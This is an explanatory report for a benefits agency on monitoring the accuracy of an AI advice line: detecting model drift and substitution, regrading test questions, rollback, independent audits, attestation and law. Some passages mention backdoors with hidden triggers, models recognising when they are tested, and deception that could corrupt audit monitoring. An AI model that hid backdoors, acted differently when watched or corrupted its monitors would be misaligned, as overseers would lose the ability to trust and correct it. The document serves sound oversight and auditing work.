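Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case involving three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so none of the three would have affected the advice line. But the agency could easily cause a similar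 fault itself by shortening its instructions or choosing a cheaper reasoning setting, so it should test its own changes as carefully as the provider's.

The evidence for another 2026 case is second-hand. In a forum post titled *August 26 Update*, a ChatGPT subscriber writes that OpenAI confirmed and fixed a fault that had sent about 3% of requests on its Pro and Thinking settings to GPT-5.5-mini.

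These cases show that a provider's tests can miss a decline that its users notice. They can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur, because providers decide which ones to publish.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

An outsider can look for a change by resending the same prompts and comparing the answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually name only their family and developer, and that a hidden instruction can make them identify as another model.

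Comparing single answers doesn't work either. When the researchers turned off random word choice and sent 100 prompts to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. The tester therefore has to collect many answers from both the service and the copy, then use a two-sample test to check whether the two sets could come from the same distribution.

One version measures how alike the answers are within each set and between the sets:

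MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

Here *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero.

To decide whether a result is large enough to be suspicious, the tester mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits give a result at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012. With an alarm level of 0.05, 5% of tests on an unchanged model raise a false alarm. A daily test would therefore raise about 18 false alarms a year if the model never changed.

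Cai and colleagues tried this test on models that a provider had secretly compressed. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test detected it no more often than chance. Compression often did little harm, though. It lowered the 70-billion-weight Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test only from 78.2% to 77.8%, but it lowered the 8-billion-weight version's score on mathematics from 20.4% to 15.2%.

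### Tests that use a local copy of the model

A tester who can run the claimed model locally has stronger methods. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API once and to their own copy 100 times. They score each answer by how high its tokens are on the local model's list of likely next tokens, then rank the API answer's score among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, so many ranks near one end show that the models differ.

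With the *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the test measures the departure from an even spread as

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)².

With 100 prompts, the test detected heavily compressed (4-bit) models in 39 to 64% of trials, averaged over all possible shares of substituted answers. It detected lightly compressed (8-bit) models in only 5 to 13% of trials, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

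Zhu and colleagues also show how a harmless difference can cause an alarm. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each answer. The two-sample test, which compares text position by position, flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with such differences more systematically. Honest providers may use different temperatures, discourage repeated words or add a standing instruction, and these choices shift all the answers together. A provider that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model instead produces a few answers that look odd one by one. The method, published in October 2026, separates the two effects in three steps:

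1. It calculates how surprising each answer is to the local copy, as *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*)/√Σ*σ*². For each token, *s* is the negative logarithm of its probability, *H* is the value of *s* that the model would expect on average, and *σ*² is the variance of *s*.
2. It finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the common shift.
3. It counts the answers with *z* still above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain. The limit was between 5 and 8 in a batch of 200.

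The team tested 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below the 10% limit the team had set. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of model, request type and substitute. Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

Substitutes closely related to the original model were harder to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the chance of detection was 33% for short answers and 69% for long ones. Doubling the number of requests raised these figures to 62% and 93%. When that release was served from its developer's own platform, the detection rate for long answers was at most 7%, even when it produced a quarter of them.

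An alarm does not prove fraud. One service that openly adds its own standing instruction set off the alarm in 79 to 99% of tests. Mei and colleagues counted penalties for repeated words among the honest settings. If they had not, the model developer's own service would have set off the alarm in 27% of tests on short answers.

### What remains possible with a closed model

The agency can't use the rank-based test or API-TAIL on its model, because both need the weights. Comparing token probabilities with a local copy, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software method, also needs them. These methods suit an organisation that buys access to an open model from a hosting company and wants to check that it is getting the model it pays for.

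For a closed model, the agency can store several answers to each of a few dozen prompts at launch, then compare them with later answers using a two-sample test. This shows whether the model has changed since launch, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much cheaper way to run such checks. It uses "border inputs", prompts with a tie for the most likely next token. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its top token, but on a border input it alternates between the tied ones. A slight change to the model can break the tie. If a prompt used to produce "yes" and "no" about equally often and now produces "yes" 95 times in 100, something has changed.

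The method uses only the output text, yet it performed as well as the best methods that use token probabilities. It costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods. Border inputs were easy to find for most of the services tested.

| Method | Reference | Works on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from a local copy, or stored answers from the same API | Yes, with stored answers |
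| Rank-based test | 100 local answers per prompt | No |
| API-TAIL | Local copy that scores each answer | No |
| Border inputs | Earlier answers from the same API | Yes |

None of these tests shows whether a change matters to callers, so the agency has to grade answers again to find out. A new version may still get the rules right even if it words everything differently, and a version that differs only slightly may start to misread one exception.

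### Repeating the 500 questions

Suppose the provider updates the model and the agency runs its 500 test questions through the service again. Accuracy has fallen from 92% to 88%:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 425 | 35 | 460 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

As in the robustness audit, changes due to chance alone should split about evenly between the two directions. McNemar's test measures how far these 50 are from an even split:

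(35 − 15)²/(35 + 15) = 400/50 = 8.

A value this large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005), so the decline is very probably real. The 95% interval for the drop is about 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points, or 130 to 670 more wrong drafts a month.

If the agency had used 500 new questions after the update and the model had scored the same 88% on them, the evidence would have been weaker, because the new questions might have been harder by chance. Repeating the same questions removes that possibility. With new questions, the standard test for two separate percentages gives a p-value of about 0.035. The agency would need two different sets of about 900 questions each to get equally strong evidence.

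The comparison is fair only if the agency keeps all 500 questions. If it kept only the 460 that the model got right at launch, the model would miss some of them the next time through ordinary variation, and no gains on the other 40 could offset those misses. Staff also have to update the answer key whenever a rule changes. If a language model does the grading, its grading can drift too, so the agency should store the old answers and have the current grader mark them along with the new ones.

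The 35 newly wrong answers are worth reading one by one. If 20 of them concern earnings limits, the agency can immediately send those questions to caseworkers and leave the rest of the service running. It should read the changed answers even if accuracy stays the same. An update that breaks 35 answers and repairs 35 others leaves McNemar's statistic at zero, but callers now get wrong answers to 35 questions that the model used to answer correctly. Staff should also redo the confidence corrections after any update.

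### A monitoring routine

If the provider offers a dated version of the model and undertakes not to alter it, the agency should use that version. This prevents surprise updates until the provider retires it, but not faults like those at Anthropic in 2025, which affected models that had kept their names. The agency therefore needs several signals, each with an alarm level that it sets in advance:

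| Signal | Alarm level | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 500 test questions each day | 10 or more wrong drafts | Run the batch again, then all 500 |
| All 500, completed every ten days | Significantly more newly wrong than newly right (p below 0.05) | Read the changed answers and hand over the affected kinds of question |
| Share of callers' questions handed over | 3 points above or below the usual 30% over a week | Look for new topics and grade 100 recent drafts |
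| 50 random live answers each week, graded by caseworkers | One severe error | Stop automatic answers to that kind of question |
| Reports from callers and caseworkers | Three in a week about the same rule | Check the service's answers against the rule |

The daily batch of 50 drafts is meant to catch a large drop in accuracy, and ten or more errors set off the alarm. If the model still gets 8% of drafts wrong, this will happen by chance at most about twice a year. If accuracy fell to 70%, the alarm would have a 96% chance of going off on the first day. A fall to 88% would set it off on only about 7% of days.

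The ten-day comparison is better at finding the smaller fall. At a level of 0.05, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a change like the one in the example, and it raises a false alarm about once a year. A stricter level of 0.01 would cut false alarms to one every five years, but the chance of detection would drop to about 60%. A false alarm only takes the agency some hours to check, so 0.05 is the better choice here.

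A change in the share of questions handed over can show that callers have begun to ask about something else, which the test questions can't reveal. Measuring this share requires no grading, and with roughly 2,300 questions a week, chance alone would rarely move it by more than two percentage points. The weekly sample of live answers also includes the new topics, but it is small, so if 4 of a month's 200 answers are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.8% and 5%.

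Reports from people can catch what all of these miss, as they did at Anthropic. Callers often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so the agency should make reporting especially easy for caseworkers and record the question, answer, time and model version with each report. It can also subscribe to the provider's status page, though the notices may give little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced degraded performance of a model in its API, but the first entry in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gave neither the cause nor the kind of error. Such a notice is a good reason to run all 500 questions that day.

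The daily test questions will still miss some faults. When Anthropic's misrouting began, it sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong server. At that rate, there is only a one-in-three chance that even one of the day's 50 test questions would be misrouted. The claim check and the caseworkers' reviews have to limit the damage from faults that small.

### Rolling back and telling callers

After a confirmed alarm, staff should first undo any recent change of their own, because they can do that within minutes. If the provider caused the problem, they can return to an earlier version of the model, if one is still available. Otherwise they need a second model they have already tested on the 500 questions.

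The agency should plan to suspend automatic answers for the affected kinds of question and tell callers how long they will have to wait. Sending every question to the five caseworkers is not a realistic fallback, because each would have to review about 100 a day, three times their present load.

The developer should also tell the public what happened. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not announce its April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little. It promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Anthropic kept a public log of its 2025 faults, *Model output quality* (2025), and closed it on 17 September with a link to the full technical account.

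An advice line needs to do more than publish a notice, because callers may already have acted on a wrong answer. If the model wrote some 3,300 drafts over ten days and its accuracy was four percentage points lower than usual, about 130 more of them were wrong. The checks will have stopped some of these. To find the rest, staff can run those days' questions through the repaired service and have caseworkers compare the old and new answers wherever they differ on an amount, a deadline or eligibility. This works only if the agency has kept the conversations and decided in advance who may read them. Anthropic found that the privacy controls protecting its users also slowed its investigation.

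The agency can then write to each affected caller to correct the mistake and explain what to do next: "On 3 March we told you that you had 30 days to return your form. The correct limit is 14 days. Because this was our mistake, we will accept your form until 2 April."

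## Getting independent audits and publishing the results

So far, everyone who has measured the advice line's errors works for the agency, which has an interest in good figures. A caller, a journalist or an ombudsman may want someone else to check those figures. An outside auditor can regrade the answers, but needs the provider's agreement to see more of the model than the agency can.

### Whether a good track record is enough

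The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, because patients got better. London concluded that measuring medical AI's accuracy carefully matters more than explaining how it works. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had defended a similar view, computational reliabilism, which holds that people may believe a computer's results if the process behind them is usually right. Evidence for this can come from tests against known results, robustness checks, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. By that standard, the agency could justify relying on its service without inspecting the model's inner workings.

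Stephen Casper and colleagues argued the opposite in 2024, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Outside tests can miss rare failures. If a fault affects one question in 20,000, a test of 3,000 random questions has only a 14% chance of including it, though the fault would reach about six of the advice line's callers a year. A backdoor that needs a particular trigger phrase would almost never turn up in a random sample. Outside tests also reveal little about why an error occurred or how the model will behave when conditions change. Models now often recognise when they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

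In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They argue that evaluators who can inspect a model's internals can find harmful capabilities no matter how the model is later deployed. That seems too optimistic, since they also acknowledge that a model can behave very differently across applications and that even its developers understand little of how it works inside.

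The comparison with medicine gives only limited support for outside testing. Aspirin has the same composition in every packet, and drug regulators inspect factories and read unpublished trial data. But a provider can change a language model overnight, and the model's earlier track record doesn't cover the new version.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The agency mostly makes claims like "2% of this month's answers are wrong", which random sampling can support. Sampling can't show that a model has no backdoor or would never help an attacker, so those claims require an auditor with more access.

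### Access in confidence

A provider can show an auditor things it doesn't publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels for this. Each combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
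| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

Even at AL1, an evaluator can get more access than an ordinary customer, such as a version of the model that never refuses requests. Token probabilities make results more precise. If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, the evaluator can read the probability of the right answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

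Evaluators also need enough time to repeat a test that went wrong. Some get more than 20 working days before a release, and others get none. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Providers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators wider access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses, and one who works for several companies could pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of all the evaluator's activity, non-disclosure agreements and on-site reading rooms. These measures also take up staff time, which is providers' other main objection to wider access.

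### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models:

| Level | What the auditors get | What they could establish | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
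| AAL-1 | A few weeks of API access to several versions, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of access to some internals, logs and staff | Whether the company's own tests can be repeated; whether it deploys the model it tested | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
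| AAL-3 | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Full access plus tamper-evident logs, signed hardware records and surprise inspections | Whether the company complies even if it is trying to cheat | New ways of cheating; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

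The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

For the agency, the most useful item in the table is the AAL-2 check that the company deploys the model it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that publishes enough for an outsider to confirm this. The rest of the audit would be much less useful to the agency because it focuses on large-scale harm. When Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with 300 recent AI incidents, they left out incidents, such as made-up citations in a book on machine learning, that did not cause very significant harm. They would probably leave out a wrong earnings limit too. A provider could therefore pass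 an AAL-2 audit even if its model gave wrong answers to 8% of the agency's callers.

### What auditors have done so far

Most outside assessors still get only black-box access, but a few have had more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Between February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) usefully states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

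In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company for a time (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning traces and review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

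Critics told NPR that this was much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and only two seemed free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

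Apollo Research and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope as well. Apollo Research had planned for six people to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in early December that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain its working conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that right as an essential part of the agreement.

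Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date for finishing an audit.

### Who pays the auditor and who approves the report

An auditor that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism. OpenAI gave METR (2026) several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies had sought control over what independent auditors published. OpenAI said it made its cuts to protect confidential information.

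Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor of frontier AI could easily depend on one client for more than that, because there are so few companies to audit. Refusing payment, as Transluce did, removes only part of the problem, since OpenAI still decides whether Transluce gets further access.

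Some of the people who wrote the proposal for assurance levels have a stake in auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work, and of the AI Underwriting Company. That company also helps to fund AVERI, the lead author's institute, according to Fortune (2026). These interests are a reason to get a second opinion on how much auditing the world needs, though they don't make the levels a bad idea.

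An audit of the advice line itself would be far cheaper than an audit of the provider. The agency could ask experienced caseworkers from another agency to regrade 500 answers. If two of them grade every answer and each grading costs £20, the bill is £20,000. The terms should protect the auditors' independence:

- They draw the sample themselves from the full record of conversations, so the agency can't leave out bad answers.
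- They compare the number of conversations with the provider's invoices, which show how much the service used the model.
- Their fee doesn't depend on the result, and the agency can correct factual mistakes in the report but can't block it.
- They list every request that the agency refused.

### Blind tests on secret questions

A blind test prevents a developer from training a model on the questions. NIST's blind-testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), began in July 2026. An organisation with suitable data gives NIST a set of questions and answers that nobody else can see. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs all of them on the same questions in a closed environment. It then publishes each model's score with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

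Readers of the results still have to trust NIST to keep the data secret and the data's owner to have the right answers. Keeping the data secret also requires the model to run where the data is kept. If NIST could reach a closed model only through the provider's API, the questions would pass through the provider's computers, as the agency's questions do.

The programme is still very small. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it started with results from one model and three tests of 641 to 10,000 trials each. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones, and that a good score is not an endorsement.

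Benefits agencies could copy the method by pooling their questions and having one trusted body run them. Each agency would then get a test that its own staff could not have tuned the service to pass.

### Hardware that signs a record of what it runs

An audit or a blind test describes one version of a model, and users can't normally tell whether that version is answering them. Secure hardware could let them check without seeing the model. Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a secure enclave, and contain a secret key for signing records. The check, known as attestation, could work like this:

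1. An auditor tests the model and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file of weights. If even one weight changes, the hash changes too.
2. When the provider starts the service, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, and that software calculates a hash of the weights.
3. A user's program sends the processor a random number. The processor signs a record containing both hashes, the random number and a key for an encrypted connection.
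4. The user's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the auditor's. The random number shows that the record is new and not a copy of an old one.
5. The program sends the question over the encrypted connection, which leads only to the enclave that signed the record.

The user then knows that the audited weights and software are handling the question. The record covers only what the processor has hashed, so the provider could still change standing instructions stored elsewhere. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so someone still has to read the program to find out.

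The user still has to trust the auditor, the chip maker and whoever has physical control of the machine. Physical control is a problem because the provider or its hosting company owns the machines it has to prove claims about. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from widely used secure processors and forge such records.

Attestation also can't show that an answer is true. A model with a perfectly valid signature can still give last year's earnings limit.

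The technology is at an early stage for large models. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure enclaves for evaluations in which each side keeps its secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in public use. Charnock and colleagues add that such enclaves require all parties to be online at once. For now, the agency has to rely on the statistical tests for drift.

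### What a deployer should publish

The agency knows more about the advice line than the provider's documents or any outside audit of the provider can tell a caller. It should publish that knowledge on one page, in plain language:

| Item | What to include | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model's dated release and the date of the last change to the service | Readers applying old figures to a new system |
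| Tested uses | The benefits, languages and kinds of question in the test | Callers relying on it for something nobody tested |
| Error rates | Wrong and severely wrong answers, with sample sizes and intervals | A lucky small sample passing for proof |
| Known failures | The kinds of question it most often gets wrong | Callers making a mistake the agency could have predicted |
| Safeguards | What software and caseworkers check, and what they don't | Callers assuming that a person has read every answer |
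| Changes | What the agency altered since the last statement, and why | Silent corrections |
| Complaints | How to get an answer checked and what happens if it was wrong | Callers bearing the cost of the agency's mistake |

The error rate should come from the weekly grading of 50 random live answers. Over 13 weeks this covers 650 answers, enough for a statement such as this:

> **How accurate is our advice line? September to November 2026**
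>
> An AI language model writes the answers on this service, and caseworkers check about a third of them before we send them. The service explains the rules for our own benefits in two languages but does not decide claims. We checked 650 answers at random and found 12 wrong, or 1.8%. The true rate is probably between 1.1% and 3.2%, so we cannot yet say that we have met our target of 2%. In our second language, 3 of 65 answers were wrong, but that sample is too small to give a reliable figure. None of the 650 answers would have cost a caller a month's payment or more, but such mistakes could still happen in up to about 1 in 200 answers. The most common mistake was leaving out an exception to an earnings limit. If you have children or a disability, we recommend asking a caseworker to confirm your limit. We have used the present version of the model since 1 September, when we also removed last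 year's rules from its documents. If you think an answer is wrong, you can reply "check this" and a caseworker will answer within two working days. If you tell us you have already acted on it, we will review your case. You can also complain to the ombudsman.

The sentence about the target is cautious because the sample is too small to support a stronger claim. If the true rate were 1.8%, the agency would have to grade about 19,000 answers before the whole interval lay below 2%.

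Few callers will read the page, because people rarely open links. But advice charities, journalists and the ombudsman will, and they can notice if a known failure stays on the list for a year. The agency should withhold only the questions in its private test and, until it has repaired a weakness, any details that would help an attacker.

### What the law requires

The most detailed general law is the European Union's AI Act. It uses "provider" more broadly than most people do, for anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. If the agency were in the EU, it would therefore probably be the provider of the advice line as well as its deployer. The main duties are:

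| Duty | Who has it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model, tell organisations that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training content | The company that supplies the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Evaluate the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The company that supplies such a model | The same dates |
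| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | The provider of the system, here probably the agency | 2 August 2026 |
| For high-risk systems, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use | The provider of the system | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
| For high-risk systems, assign people to oversee them, monitor them and keep logs | The deployer | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

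In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding on benefits. An agency should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act before planning around it.

Whether the advice line is high-risk depends on what it does. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A service that only explains the rules may fall outside that category, but one that tells a caller she qualifies is much closer to it. The Act sets no maximum error rate even for high-risk systems, so the 2% target would remain the agency's decision.

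The Act's documentation duties should help deployers, since the company has to describe a model's limits to those who build on it. They don't entitle the agency to inspect the model. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators of the most powerful models. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", and they designed their three levels to fill that gap.

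California and New York also have laws for developers of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues judge that these laws only partly cover unintended behaviour, which includes harmful errors, while the EU's code covers it fully.

### Liability and insurance

A caller who loses money because of a wrong answer needs a way to get it back. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told a customer in November 2022 that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after the journey. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

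Two of the tribunal's reasons matter for any deployer. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because a chatbot is part of the company's website. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. A deployer that adds citations may therefore still bear the risk of a wrong answer. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

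A public agency's callers may be in a weaker position than an airline's customers. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from a government employee could not entitle a retired welder to money that the statute didn't allow. The welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. No AI was involved, but the advice line could easily make the same mistake. Its callers would then depend on the agency's willingness to compensate them, so the agency's public statement should promise a review.

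The EU's new product liability rules will also do little to help them. The rules treat software as a product and apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. But they cover injury, property damage and loss of data, not missed benefit payments.

Insurance can ensure that there is money to pay a caller's successful claim, though it doesn't give the caller any new right. The agency can probably cover routine errors from its budget, because it can predict roughly how many there will be. Insurance is more useful for a rare large loss, such as an update that makes hundreds of callers miss a deadline. That kind of loss is also hard to insure, because the same update could cause many deployers to claim at once.

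Insurers have a financial reason to ask for error rates, logs and audits before they set a price. Fortune reports that this could lead insurers or investors to push AI companies to accept independent audits. A deployer that has followed the steps so far would have most of that evidence ready. It should still read the policy's exclusions, because general liability insurance may not cover errors by AI systems.
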